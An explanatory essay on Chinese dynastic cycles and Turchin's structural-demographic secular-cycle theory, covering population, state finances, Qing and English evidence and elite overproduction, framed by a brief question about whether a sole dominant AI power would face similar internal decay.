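# Dynastic and secular cycles in unified empires, and whether a single dominant AI power would follow them

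## What dynastic cycles and secular cycles are

Dynastic cycles and secular cycles are two explanations of why large states rise, decay and fall. The dynastic cycle comes from Chinese historians, who blamed decline on the conduct of rulers. The secular cycle comes from social scientists working since the 1970s, who blame population growth, competition within the upper class and failing state finances. Both bear on whether a power without rivals can decay from within. This question arises most clearly for a unified empire, a state that rules most of its known political world and has no neighbor of equal power. Since no equal neighbor can have brought such a state down, historians look for causes inside it, although peoples from beyond the frontier often completed its fall.

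The question also arises for a sole AI power, meaning an AI system, or a group of people commanding AI systems, that no rival can challenge. None exists today, and whether one would last depends partly on whether the causes that wore down unified empires would also affect it.

### The Chinese account

The Chinese account began as a justification for conquest. When the Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty around 1046 BCE, they had to explain why a supposedly divine royal house had lost its throne. Their answer was the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that Heaven grants rule to the just and withdraws it from the unjust. They said that Heaven had once taken the Mandate from the Xia and given it to the Shang, and had now taken it from the Shang and given it to the Zhou for the same reason.

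Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, turned this into a theory of history. According to *In the Shadow of the Decay* (Rogacz 2017), he held that the Xia, Shang and Zhou each gained the throne through benevolence and lost it for lack of benevolence, so order and chaos alternate. In his view, Heaven shows its choice through events, including the people's acceptance of a new ruler, rather than through speech. Mencius put the length of a cycle at about 500 years, though Rogacz notes that he had to count Confucius, who never ruled, as a king to make the history fit that length. Xunzi, the other great Confucian of the age, denied that Heaven intervenes in history.

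The doctrine explains almost nothing, because if events reveal Heaven's choice, then whoever wins had the Mandate, and no outcome can count against the theory. Some scholars therefore read it only as a way of legitimizing power. Mencius meant more than that, since he thought that no one without benevolence had ever won the whole world. About a century later, the state of Qin conquered all its rivals with little claim to benevolence, and later Confucians took consolation in how quickly it fell.

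In its developed form, the dynastic cycle has a fixed series of stages. A vigorous founder unites the country and receives the Mandate. Peace brings prosperity, and the population grows. Over the generations, the court becomes corrupt and the administration slack. Then a flood or drought that a healthy state would have survived leads to famine. Hungry subjects rebel, civil war breaks out, and people conclude that the ruler has lost the Mandate. Rival states fight over the country until one wins and its ruler founds the next dynasty.

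The best-known summary of the dynastic cycle is the opening of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a historical novel about the wars that ended the Han dynasty: what is long divided must unite, and what is long united must divide. The line contains two claims, that united empires decay and that divided territory reunites under a single ruler, and either could be true without the other. The story of the corrupt last emperor doesn't explain why reunification should happen.

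The main periods between the first unification and the end of the monarchy were these:

| Period | Dates | Unity or division |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–206 BCE | United |
| Han | 202 BCE–220 CE | United, except around the reign of the usurper Wang Mang (9–23 CE) |
| Three Kingdoms | 220–280 | Divided |
| Western Jin | 266–316 | United from 280, in civil war for much of the time |
| Eastern Jin, Sixteen Kingdoms, Northern and Southern Dynasties | 317–589 | Divided |
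| Sui | 581–618 | United from 589 |
| Tang | 618–907 | United, with weak control of the provinces after 755 |
| Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms | 907–979 | Divided |
| Song | 960–1279 | Most of China proper until 1127, then only the south |
| Yuan (Mongol) | 1271–1368 | United from 1279 |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | United |
| Qing (Manchu) | 1644–1912 | United |

By these dates, China was divided for about a quarter of the time, even if the Song is counted as a unified empire until 1127. The Song had strong neighbors to the north throughout, so the divided share would be larger on a stricter count.

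### Why historians distrust the scheme

Most of the evidence for moral decline comes from people with a reason to find it. A new dynasty usually had its scholars compile the official history of the one before. This work became a government undertaking under the Tang, and even conquerors continued it. The Mongols produced the history of the Song, and the Manchus produced that of the Ming. The compilers praised founders and condemned last rulers as depraved, including some who were not. These verdicts have lasted. Wang Mang took the throne from the Han, and historians serving the restored Han portrayed him as a usurper. A modern list of Chinese periods at the University of California, San Diego, still introduces him as a "terrorist bandit (or reformer)".

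Official historians also assumed that only one rightful sovereign could exist at a time. When China was divided, they had to pick one court as the true heir and demote the others, which made the succession of dynasties look tidier than it was. Students still learn the tidy version. Columbia University's *China—Timeline of Historical Periods* includes a song for memorizing the dynasties that goes straight from Han to Sui, skipping more than three and a half centuries in which China was mostly divided.

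John Fairbank, who helped found the study of modern China in the United States, objected on broader grounds. In *East Asia: The Great Tradition* (1960), written with Edwin Reischauer, he called the cycle "a major block" to understanding Chinese history. He thought it was valid only as "a somewhat superficial political pattern" lying over deeper changes in technology, the economy, society and culture. The historian Morris Rossabi adds that the scheme gives emperors and courts too much weight and makes periods without a strong dynasty look unimportant. *Periodization and Historical Patterns in Chinese History* quotes the historian Paul Halsall, who says that dividing history by dynasty can mislead readers into expecting a break in ordinary life wherever a ruling house fell and continuity wherever one survived.

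Defenders of the cycle can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the political pattern holds. The Han and the Tang were long and stable, both ended in disorder and division, and a later ruler restored central power each time. This pattern doesn't depend on how virtuous the last emperor was. Defenders can also point to the material causes already in the list of stages, where overpopulation and a bad harvest do as much damage as corruption.

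The Chinese Communist Party has also worried about the cycle. In 1945 the politician Huang Yanpei asked Mao Zedong how he meant to escape it, and Mao answered that public oversight would keep the government from slackening. After 1949 party theorists considered the problem solved because they believed such cycles belonged to feudal societies. The collapse of the Soviet Union changed their minds. Xi Jinping's answer is "self-revolution", meaning that the party must keep purging itself of corruption. The party treats internal decay as a serious danger even though it has no domestic rivals, but this is not evidence that the cycle is real.

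### From moral decline to measurable causes

Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, came to the subject by studying revolutions. Goldstone (2017) recalls in *Demographic Structural Theory* that he wanted to know how governments with armies, bureaucracies and great financial resources could lose control. He noticed that revolutions combine several conflicts that otherwise occur separately: elites turn against the state, elites fight one another, and peasants and townspeople rise. He also noticed that revolutions cluster in time. One wave spread across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another came in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Such clusters would be unlikely if the conflicts arose independently, so he looked for one force that could drive them all.

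He found the link between population growth and revolt by accident. In 1978 a course he was to help teach at Harvard fell through, and the only vacancy left was in a course on American family demography. There he learned how widely the postwar baby boom had affected housing, universities, wages and public budgets, and he wondered what a longer period of population growth would do to a rigid farming economy. He then spent several weeks in the library gathering population figures. He reports that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900, but had hardly grown during the quiet periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760.

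Much of the support for this argument comes from the quiet periods, because population grew before many events and a list of revolutions alone would prove little. But the cases are not independent. Goldstone attributes the later pause in population growth to severe weather and epidemics across much of the world, so Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China are closer to one case than to three separate ones.

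Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the idea outright. Theda Skocpol, then the leading young scholar of revolutions, told him among other things that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. He narrowed the project to the English Revolution of 1640, where the data were best, and later widened it again. *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* appeared in 1991, with England, France, the Ottoman Empire and China as its main cases. Sociologists gave it their association's top book award. Most historians rejected it, and Lawrence Stone, whose work on English elites Goldstone had used, attacked it in the *New York Review of Books*.

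The book founded structural-demographic theory, which holds that instability grows from three strains acting together. They are popular immiseration (a lasting fall in ordinary people's living standards), elite overproduction (more people seeking elite positions than there are positions to fill) and fiscal distress (a state's growing inability to pay for what it must do). Goldstone combined measures of all three into a political stress index. The three strains can in principle be measured from wages, university enrollments or treasury accounts, whereas the Mandate of Heaven could only be inferred from who won.

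Goldstone's theory explained breakdowns but not cycles, because it attributed changes in population to outside causes, mainly disease and weather. In *Historical Dynamics* (2003), Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had studied why animal populations rise and fall, added the effect of instability on population. Population growth leads to instability, which then reduces the population because civil war raises deaths and, *Structural-Demographic Theory* adds, lowers births. The feedback is delayed, as it is between predators and prey. When prey become scarce, predators take time to starve, so the prey stay scarce for longer than the food supply would suggest. Turchin argued in 2009 that delayed feedback of this kind tends to produce oscillations, and that demographers had left it out of their models of human populations. With this feedback, a society could rise and decline repeatedly without any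 outside shock.

### The four phases

The fullest statement of the theory is Turchin and Nefedov (2009), in *Secular Cycles*. Sergey Nefedov is a Russian historian, and "secular" has nothing to do with religion here: it means century-long. A secular cycle is a rise and fall of population, order and state strength that lasts two to three centuries. The book traces eight of them in four societies, using population, prices, wages, elite numbers and incomes, state finances and unrest. Turchin and Nefedov date the phases as follows:

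| Cycle | Expansion | Stagflation | Crisis | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Plantagenet | 1150–1260 | 1260–1315 | 1315–1400 | 1400–1485 |
| England, Tudor-Stuart | 1485–1580 | 1580–1640 | 1640–1660 | 1660–1730 |
| France, Capetian | 1150–1250 | 1250–1315 | 1315–1365 | 1365–1450 |
| France, Valois | 1450–1520 | 1520–1570 | 1570–1600 | 1600–1660 |
| Rome, Republic | 350–180 BCE | 180–130 BCE | 130–30 BCE | none listed |
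| Rome, Principate | 27 BCE–96 CE | 96–165 | 165–197 | 197–285 |
| Russia, Muscovy | 1460–1530 | 1530–1565 | 1565–1615 | none listed |
| Russia, Romanov | 1620–1800 | 1800–1905 | 1905–1922 | none listed |

The four societies studied do not include China or most other unified empires. This is a problem because the theory should work best where outside interference is weakest. Only Rome from the later Republic onward comes close to the definition of a unified empire, and even Rome had Parthia on its eastern border. The Principate, the period that began with Augustus, is therefore the most useful of the eight cycles for seeing how the phases work. The Roman figures below come from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a long blog essay on the work.

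In the expansion phase, population recovers from the last disaster. Land is plentiful, wages are high, elites are few and live fairly modestly, and the state takes in more than it spends. Augustus came to power after a century of civil wars that had cut the population by about 30 percent from its earlier peak. The population then grew from about 40 million to 65 million by the middle of the second century, and wheat prices held steady until 96 CE.

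Stagflation, the modern economic term for stagnation combined with rising prices, sets in when the land fills up. Population still grows, but slowly. Wages fall, rents rise, and landless people move to the towns. This is a golden age for landowners, and from a distance it can look like one for the whole society. But the state's real revenues decline while its army and bureaucracy cost more, according to the book's summary table, which a reader has copied out in *secular trends*. Roman wheat prices doubled during the second century, and legionary pay fell by a third.

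The crisis phase begins when the state can no longer cope with these strains. Population drops, the state goes bankrupt, rulers lose control of the army, and peasants, cities and elite factions revolt. In Rome this phase began in 165 CE with the Antonine Plague, which, according to the review, killed 30 percent of the empire's people. Commodus, who became sole emperor fifteen years later, was murdered, as were his next two successors.

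In the depression phase, the population does not recover, although a simple theory of overpopulation would predict that it should, since the survivors have land to spare. War and plague have reduced the number of peasants faster than the number of elites, who keep fighting over a smaller surplus, and the fighting keeps the population down. Attempts to restore the state fail repeatedly, sometimes for a century or more. Rome had 27 emperors in about fifty years of the third century. The remaining elites have reason to cooperate only when enough of the others have died or sunk into poverty. Diocletian took power in 284 and rebuilt central authority.

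Expansion and stagflation make up the integrative phase of a cycle, when order mostly holds, and crisis and depression make up the disintegrative phase.

The measurements also depend on judgment. Insight Turkey's review of *Secular Cycles* objects that "the elite", "the state" and "instability" cannot simply be counted from the records. A historian who plots revolts per decade, for example, must first decide what counts as a revolt. The Slate Star Codex review praises the mass of data but raises the concern that the book uses different statistics for different societies, and some other indicators for Rome that the reviewer looked up did not show the same peaks. As with the official Chinese histories, the danger is that people who already know the pattern choose the evidence, though other scholars can at least check a price series.

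### Three events that are often confused

In the traditional account, the loss of the Mandate covers three different events. In a change of dynasty, one ruling house replaces another. In a collapse of order, the central government loses control of much of the territory to revolt or civil war. In a break-up, the empire divides into several lasting states, none of which can rule the others. For a sole AI power, the equivalents would be a change in who commands it, a loss of control over what it governs, and a split into several powers.

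These events often happen together, as they did when the Han ended, but not always. In 960 a general took the throne in a nearly bloodless coup and founded the Song. The Flavian emperors replaced the family of Augustus after a civil war of about a year, in 69 CE, well within Rome's expansion phase. Order can also collapse under a dynasty that survives. The rebellion of the general An Lushan broke the Tang government's control of the provinces in 755, yet the Tang kept the throne until 907. The Taiping rebels held a large part of the Yangzi valley in the 1850s and early 1860s, and the Qing lasted until 1912. In 1644 order collapsed and the Ming lost the throne, but the country did not stay divided, because the Manchus took over most of it within about two decades.

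Secular cycles concern the collapse of order, so a list of dynasties is a poor guide to them. Slate Star Codex's review applied the theory to China anyway and found three cycles between 221 BCE and the Sui, lasting roughly 240, 240 and 320 years. This required splitting the Han dynasty between two cycles while keeping both halves of the Jin in one, which the review concedes a hostile reader would find convenient. It argues that wages, prices and unrest mark the boundaries of a cycle, rather than the names of ruling houses, but it had no such data for China.

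## Population growth, living standards and the state budget

Structural-demographic theory starts with the role of farmland in an agrarian empire, where nearly everyone farms and the state depends on what farmers produce beyond their own needs. Population growth can therefore impoverish both the people and the treasury, even under honest and capable rulers. Turchin wrote equations for this process that can be used to calculate when a state should run short of money, and the results can be compared with the records of real states.

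### From peace to deficit

Thomas Malthus, an English economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it strains the food supply, and that famine, disease and war then reduce it. Goldstone and Turchin added the state to this argument.

Peace lets the population grow. Each family then has less land, or has to farm poorer soil. Each additional worker still raises the total harvest, but by less than the one before, so output per head falls. People without enough land compete for work, which pushes wages down.

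The state's income falls faster than the farmers' output, because people must eat before they can pay taxes. Suppose a family needs one ton of grain a year and produces two, leaving a taxable surplus of one ton. If output falls by a quarter, to one and a half tons, the surplus falls by half. Meanwhile, a larger population needs more soldiers, police, officials and public works, so the state's costs keep rising.

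Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, described a similar sequence, and Turchin drew on both him and Goldstone. In Ibn Khaldun's account, new states spend little and tax lightly, so their populations grow. Prosperity then leads to higher spending. Once the population stops growing, the state can keep up that spending only by raising taxes, and the higher taxes ruin the economy.

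Slate Star Codex explains why a population at the limit of its food supply is unlikely to stay poor but stable indefinitely. People living at subsistence have nothing to spare, so a failed harvest kills many of them, disease spreads easily among the survivors, and hungry men will fight for any warlord who feeds them. The population therefore falls in large disasters rather than small corrections. Hunger can also reduce tax revenue directly. *Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties* describes older models that divide the population into farmers, bandits and rulers. In these models, some farmers become bandits when food is short, which leaves fewer farmers to tax and more bandits stealing from them.

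### Turchin's demographic-fiscal model

Turchin, in *Historical Dynamics*, turned this argument into a model with two changing quantities, population and state reserves. Wittmann and Kuehn (2024), in *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics*, reproduce his equations. ("Cliodynamics" is Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history.)

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/k(S))

dS/dt = ρ0N(1 − N/k(S)) − βN

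k(S) = k0 + cS/(s0 + S)

The first line gives the yearly change in population, and the second gives the yearly change in reserves. The third shows how reserves affect the number of people the land can support.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Population |
| S | Accumulated state reserves, measured in grain, which cannot fall below zero |
| t | Time, in years |
| r | Yearly population growth per head when land is plentiful |
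| k(S) | Carrying capacity: the population at which farmers produce no surplus |
| k0 | Carrying capacity without a state |
| c | The most that a strong state can add to k0 |
| s0 | The level of reserves at which the state has added half of c |
| ρ0 | Yearly tax revenue per head when land is plentiful |
| β | Yearly state spending per head |

Ecologists calculate r as the birth rate minus the death rate in ideal conditions, as *Generating upward sweeps in population using the Turchin–Korotayev model* (2015) explains.

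Turchin and Korotayev (2006), in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*, assume that surplus per head falls linearly as population grows and reaches zero at the carrying capacity, which gives the factor (1 − N/k). They also assume that population growth per head is proportional to surplus per head, which gives the first equation. If the state takes a fixed share of the surplus, its revenue per head is ρ0(1 − N/k). Spending per head stays at β, so total spending rises in proportion to population.

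Carrying capacity depends on the state. A strong state suppresses internal war, so farmers can work all the usable land instead of only the fields near fortified settlements. It can also build canals, roads and flood defenses.

The budget balances when revenue per head equals spending per head, or when ρ0(1 − N/k) = β. Solving for N gives N = (1 − β/ρ0)k, and the state runs a deficit at any larger population. With ρ0 = 1 and β = 0.25, the budget balances at a population of 0.75k. The table below shows the budget at several population sizes, with k held at 100 for simplicity.

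| Population | Revenue per head | Total revenue | Total spending | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 18.75 | 6.25 | +12.5 |
| 37.5 | 0.625 | 23.4 | 9.4 | +14.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | +12.5 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 9 | 22.5 | −13.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

Revenue is highest when the population is at half the carrying capacity, but the yearly budget surplus peaks earlier, at a population of 37.5. Winterhalder and Puleston's *The Exchequer's Guide to Population Ecology and Resource Exploitation* uses a much more detailed model of an agrarian state and also finds that surplus production peaks early in population growth. Deficits begin while the population is still growing and most people live above subsistence, so a state in this model can go bankrupt without a famine.

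### Why reserves hide the problem

Reserves keep growing as long as revenue exceeds spending, even if the surplus gets smaller every year. In the example, the yearly surplus starts to shrink when the population passes 37.5, but the treasury keeps growing until the population reaches 75, when deficits begin. With r = 0.02, which means growth of 2 percent a year on empty land, the population takes about 80 years to grow from 37.5 to 75, and a minister who looked only at the treasury would see it growing throughout.

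The state's reserves run out faster when carrying capacity depends on them. Wittmann and Kuehn use k0 = 1, c = 3 and s0 = 10, with the same values of r, ρ0 and β as above, and start with a population of 0.5 and an empty treasury. When the equations are calculated in ten-year steps, the reserve grows for about 160 years, peaks at about 49, and runs out roughly 90 years later. Nearly half of the peak reserve is lost in the last two decades.

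The loss accelerates because falling reserves lower the carrying capacity, k. For example, when reserves drop from 30 to 10, k falls from 3.25 to 2.5, but the population is by then about 3.1. The land can no longer support everyone, and tax revenue disappears. *Model of demographic cycles in a traditional society* objects to simple equations in which population approaches its limit smoothly, because real populations can overshoot the limit and crash. In Turchin's model, the overshoot happens because the limit falls.

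The exact timing means little because the reserve in this example peaks at about 75 years of spending, far more than any real treasury is likely to have held. A smaller reserve would run out sooner, but it would still peak when the deficits began.

The original model produces one rise and fall, but not a repeating cycle. After the collapse, carrying capacity returns to k0, and the population falls toward that level and stays there. A new state can build up reserves only while the population is below 0.75k0, so no state ever forms again. Wittmann and Kuehn point out that a second cycle needs an outside disturbance that either reduces the population or gives the state new resources.

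Turchin and Korotayev fixed this by adding internal war as a third quantity, W:

dW/dt = aN² − bW − αS

War becomes more intense as population grows, because rival groups meet more often. It dies down as people tire of it and as state reserves suppress it. The constants a, b and α set the strength of these effects. In this version, carrying capacity depends on war instead of directly on reserves, and war also kills people. Once war has reduced the population, the surplus recovers and a new state can form without outside help. The cycle repeats every one to three centuries, depending on the values of the constants.

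Wittmann and Kuehn raise other problems with the original model. If β is zero, the population grows to its maximum and the state never collapses. In these equations stored grain raises the carrying capacity but spending does not, so a state that built no canals would do better than one that did. Raising the tax rate, however high it already is, also benefits both the state and the population. Wittmann and Kuehn therefore propose a model in which a rich state eventually harms its people through exploitation and war. This model also produces cycles once certain values pass a critical level. Because different assumptions lead to the same pattern, the ability of Turchin's equations to produce cycles is weak evidence that he has found the right cause.

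### Population and wages in England

Some of the best evidence for testing the first steps of the argument comes from England. Turchin and Korotayev call its population history from 1540 to 1800 probably the most accurately known in the world before 1800. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed it from parish records of baptisms, burials and marriages, and estimated that England had fewer than 3 million people in 1541 and more than 5 million in the 1650s.

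Wages moved in the opposite direction. Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins compiled the best-known index of real wages (wages adjusted for prices), which covers building workers in southern England. The index fell by more than half between the late fifteenth century and the early seventeenth. Population stopped growing after the 1650s, and wages then recovered part of the loss. Malthus would have predicted this pattern, and the civil war of the 1640s came when wages were near their lowest. But the index measures daily pay, so it misses changes in how many days people worked. Builders were also a small minority in a country of farmers, many of whom grew some of their own food.

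Economic historians disagree about how strongly population affected wages. According to *Modeling Malthusian Dynamics in Pre-industrial Societies*, most of them accepted the Malthusian view until work by Lee and Anderson in 2002 led many to dispute it. The usual starting point is an equation that Lee published in 1980:

ln w = μ + ρt − η ln N + ε

Here w is the real wage, N is population, μ is a constant, ρt is a steady trend over time, and ε covers everything else. (This ρ is unrelated to Turchin's ρ0.) The dispute is mainly about η, which measures how far wages fall as population grows. Doubling the population halves the wage if η is 1 and lowers it by about 29 percent if η is 0.5. If η is close to zero, the Malthusian mechanism is very weak. Estimating η is hard because population and farming methods both changed slowly, and a few centuries contain only a few large swings.

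Turchin and Korotayev tested whether English population and unrest affected each other between 1450 and 1800. Population stagnated or fell during the Wars of the Roses in the late fifteenth century and the revolutionary period of the seventeenth. It grew fast in the mostly peaceful sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. A simple statistical model using both quantities accounted for 85 to 93 percent of the variation. However, they had smoothed the record of unrest, which can make a fit look better than it is. To check for this, they fitted the model to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. The predictions were good, but each half contained only about one rise and fall.

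The test also leaves out wages and state finances, so it supports a link between population and unrest but can't show that poverty or an empty treasury explains it. England may also be an unusually favorable case, since the sea protected it from its neighbors. Turchin and Korotayev report that outside events, such as the Black Death and wars in France, affected medieval England much more.

### Land and money under the Qing

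China under the Qing is a closer test, because it was a unified empire until the European powers arrived in force. In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) collected figures for land and state finances and concluded that the theory explains the dynasty's fall better than drought, famine or foreign war does.

China had about 125 million people in 1700 and more than 400 million in 1850. New crops such as maize and sweet potatoes fed many of the additional people, but the supply of land did not keep up:

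| Year | Population (millions) | Arable land (millions of mu) | Land per head as published (mu) | Land divided by population (mu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 120 | 1,036 | 7.87 | 8.6 |
| 1766 | 200 | 1,036 | 4.98 | 5.2 |
| 1790 | 300 | 1,009 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| 1812 | 350 | 1,050 | 2.89 | 3.0 |
| 1887 | 400 | 1,126 | 2.78 | 2.8 |

Arable land per head fell from 7.87 to 2.78 mu, or from about half a hectare to a sixth of a hectare, since a mu in this study is about 614 square meters. These dates come from the study's table, but its text gives the same two figures for 1736 and 1851, which would make the decline much faster. The published figure for 1600 also doesn't match the totals next to it, as the last column shows. Either way, land per head fell by about two-thirds, and on the table's dates most of the fall came before 1790.

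The land totals are suspiciously flat for a period in which farmers were opening new fields. Landowners had good reason to hide these fields from the tax collector, and if many did, the decline was smaller than the table shows.

Other evidence also suggests that living standards fell. Output per head declined from a peak around 1700, and estimated real wages follow land per head fairly closely (a correlation of 0.77). In prison records from the Australian colony of Victoria, the average height of unskilled Chinese laborers fell from 164 centimeters in 1810–50 to below 162 at the end of the century. Migrants in a foreign prison do not represent Chinese farmers well, but a wider study of Chinese heights also found a decline after 1850. However, rice prices stayed fairly stable through the first part of Qing rule, although growing pressure on the land should have pushed them up.

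State finances worsened later than land per person did. The wars that established Qing rule nearly emptied the treasury, which held only 3.32 million taels (a unit of silver by weight) in 1678. After 1681 the state ran steady surpluses, which covered campaigns as expensive as the one against the Dzungars of Central Asia in 1715–26, which cost about 50 million taels. The White Lotus rebellion of 1794–1804 cost about 53 million and nearly used up the cash reserve, but yearly revenue still exceeded spending until 1840.

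After that, the Qing faced far higher costs than before. Suppressing the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 cost more than 290 million taels, over five times as much as the White Lotus war. Other rebellions broke out at the same time, an expedition to Xinjiang in the 1870s cost another 70 to 80 million, and foreign powers demanded indemnities after defeating China.

Three features of the Qing state made these costs harder to meet. The first was light taxation, a principle of Chinese government since the Han. The Qing taxed less than Japan or the states of Western Europe, and often granted exemptions. In Turchin's model, light taxation corresponds to a low ρ0. If ρ0 is 0.5 instead of 1, with β still at 0.25, deficits begin when the population reaches half the carrying capacity instead of three-quarters. Many peasants found even light taxes hard to pay, partly because local officials collected more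 than they passed on.

The second problem was a shortage of silver. During the nineteenth century, less silver came into China and more left to pay for opium. Prices fell, and so did the state's ability to raise money. When silver was scarce, peasants could pay their land tax in copper, but local magistrates set the exchange rate and could keep some of the difference. Some economic historians think interruptions in the silver supply caused more revolts than bad weather did. Silver shortages depended mostly on foreign trade, so population growth can't explain them.

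The Qing also had almost no way to borrow. China had no central bank until 1905, so the government could not spread the cost of a war over later decades. Instead, it asked merchants for contributions and sold academic degrees. Turchin's model also rules out borrowing, because S can't fall below zero. Borrowing would have helped pay for a single war, but it would only have postponed the crisis if spending had permanently exceeded revenue.

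The Qing figures fit the first half of the theory better than the second. In the model, spending rises because a larger population needs a larger government. But Orlandi and colleagues report that administrative costs stayed largely the same and that wars, indemnities and reforms caused the increase. Regular deficits began around the time of the first war with Britain, and the largest new expense was a rebellion. Population pressure may have helped to cause that rebellion. If so, the shortage of money was more a result of the revolt than a cause of it.

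The public granaries fit the theory better. The state stored grain to relieve famine, which helped it survive serious droughts in the early eighteenth century. After the 1780s the granaries became less and less available, just as land per head was reaching its lowest levels. When the Qianlong emperor ordered relief in Zhili province in 1792, he found that officials had greatly overstated the province's reserves.

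### Doubts about Chinese population figures

For earlier dynasties, the evidence depends mainly on censuses that governments took to collect taxes. Turchin (2009), in *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies*, lists several problems with them. Late in a dynasty, corrupt or lazy officials often falsified or invented the numbers. The censuses counted taxable households, and historians often don't know how many people to assume per household. The territory the state controlled also changed between counts.

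Turchin replies that experts disagree mainly about the absolute numbers and largely agree about the rises and falls. This is a good answer to uncertainty about household size, which affects every count in roughly the same way. But it doesn't address another problem he mentions, which is that a state can't count people in territory it no longer controls. A civil war would therefore make the recorded population fall even if nobody died, producing the same pattern that the theory predicts.

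China's population grew from about 12 million to 60 million under the Western Han, but a census in 57 CE, after the civil wars around Wang Mang's reign, recorded only 21 million. Turchin and Korotayev conclude that at least half of the population had been lost. Some of the missing people had certainly died, but others may have fled or gone unregistered, and the census doesn't distinguish between these groups.

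The same uncertainty affects their statistical tests. For the five centuries from 200 BCE, they found that population size accounted for 72 percent of the variation in how fast internal war increased or decreased. But the population figures came at irregular intervals, so they had to fill in the gaps. They also left out the years from 300 to 600, which cover the longest period of division, because the population estimates were too weak.

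Evidence that doesn't depend on a working government or honest tax officials would be more convincing. The archaeologist Tamara Lewit calculated the share of excavated settlements in the western Roman Empire that were occupied at different times. Occupation rose and fell twice between the first century BCE and the fifth century CE, and the third-century decline was worst in the regions that suffered most from invasions. Small settlements may have emptied first, in which case this measure exaggerates the loss of population.

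### When the land can support more people

Better farming raises the carrying capacity, and this happened in China at least twice. Before the eleventh century, each of China's population peaks was 50 to 60 million. In the twelfth century the population reached 100 to 120 million, because farmers had settled the south and planted new, higher-yielding varieties of rice. The second large increase began in the eighteenth century.

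Bennett (2016), in *The Spread of Agrarian States*, notes that most models of the theory assume a fixed carrying capacity. In Turchin's model, the state can raise it, but only up to a maximum. In a test over a long historical period, population therefore matters less than its ratio to carrying capacity, so Turchin and Korotayev divided the English population by an estimate of carrying capacity based on wheat yields.

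Population growth may lead to better farming. The economist Michael Kremer argued that each person has about the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population produces more inventions. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, write his assumption as dT/dt = bNT, where T is the level of technology, N is population and b is inventiveness per person. A tenfold increase in population therefore raises the percentage growth rate of technology tenfold. Kremer's argument fits the long acceleration of world population growth until the early 1970s. It doesn't rule out crises in particular countries, where population can grow faster than food production for a century or more even if farming eventually catches up.

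Turchin's equations give the rate at which farming would have to improve to prevent a crisis. If k grows by a constant proportion g each year, whatever the state does, the ratio N/k settles at 1 − g/r. Since deficits begin when the ratio exceeds 1 − β/ρ0, the state stays solvent only if g/r exceeds β/ρ0. With r = 0.02 and β/ρ0 = 0.25, carrying capacity must grow by more than 0.5 percent a year, or double about every 140 years. China's peak population took around four centuries to double between the Tang and the Song, a rate of less than 0.2 percent a year. At that pace, improvements in farming would delay a deficit but not prevent it.

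Industrial economies have grown much faster than 0.5 percent a year for long periods. Turchin and Korotayev end their study of England in 1800 for this reason, since they designed the theory for agrarian societies. Industrialization also undermines the assumption that people have more children when surplus rises. Birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and Turchin wrote in 2009 that most European countries had shrinking populations. A modern state can still run out of money, but usually for other reasons. When a population ages, for example, the cost of supporting retired people rises while the number of workers falls, so β can increase even if N does not.

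## Elite overproduction

Population growth can create competition at the top of society as well as at the bottom. The number of posts for ministers, judges and governors seldom grows as fast as the number of people who want them. Structural-demographic theorists treat this mismatch as a separate cause of instability. It could also affect rich modern countries, where farmland no longer limits living standards.

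### Elites, aspirants and counter-elites

Elites are the small share of the population who hold power through wealth, office, armed force or influence over what people believe. In *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, Turchin (2013) separates elites who inherited their position from those who reached it by their own efforts. Aspirants want elite status and usually base their claim on new wealth or a degree. Turchin also counts as aspirants the younger sons of elite families, who will drop out of the elite unless they find a position. Counter-elites are failed aspirants who have become radical and turned against the regime.

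Elite overproduction can also happen when the number of elite positions falls, even if the number of aspirants does not rise. For example, a government may abolish posts or an employer may automate them.

One person can belong to more than one of these groups. A rich Chinese merchant who wanted his son to become an official was already part of the elite by wealth but still aspired to office for his family. Anyone who counts elites therefore has to choose which kind of position to count, and much of the dispute about the United States comes from this choice.

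### Why aspirants outnumber posts

The simplest cause is natural population growth. Scott Alexander notes in his Slate Star Codex review, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Elite Overproduction*, that a kingdom has one king and one minister of the economy no matter how many people live in it. Nobles also eat better than peasants, so more of their children may survive.

Polygamy should speed up elite overproduction, because elite men with several wives have more sons who need elite positions. Pollock's *End Times*, a set of notes on Turchin's 2023 book of the same name, gives cycles of about 100 years for polygamous societies and 200 years or more for monogamous ones. China fits this pattern poorly, since rich Chinese men kept concubines but the Qing cycle lasted about 270 years. The examination system may explain why, since few Qing officials owed their rank to their fathers.

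The elite grows through upward mobility as well as through having more births than deaths. When a growing population pushes wages down, employers and landlords keep a larger share of what workers produce. Turchin calls this shift of income from workers to owners the "wealth pump". Some commoners become employers and grow rich, and their families then expect the status that goes with wealth.

Turchin's 2013 equations for this process are short:

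dE/dt = rE + μN

μ = μ0(w0/w − 1)

E is the number of elites, N is the total population and r is the rate of natural increase. The relative wage, w, is the typical worker's wage divided by economic output per head. Net movement into the elite, μ, is zero when w equals w0, positive when w is lower and negative when w is higher. The constant μ0 sets how strongly μ responds to w.

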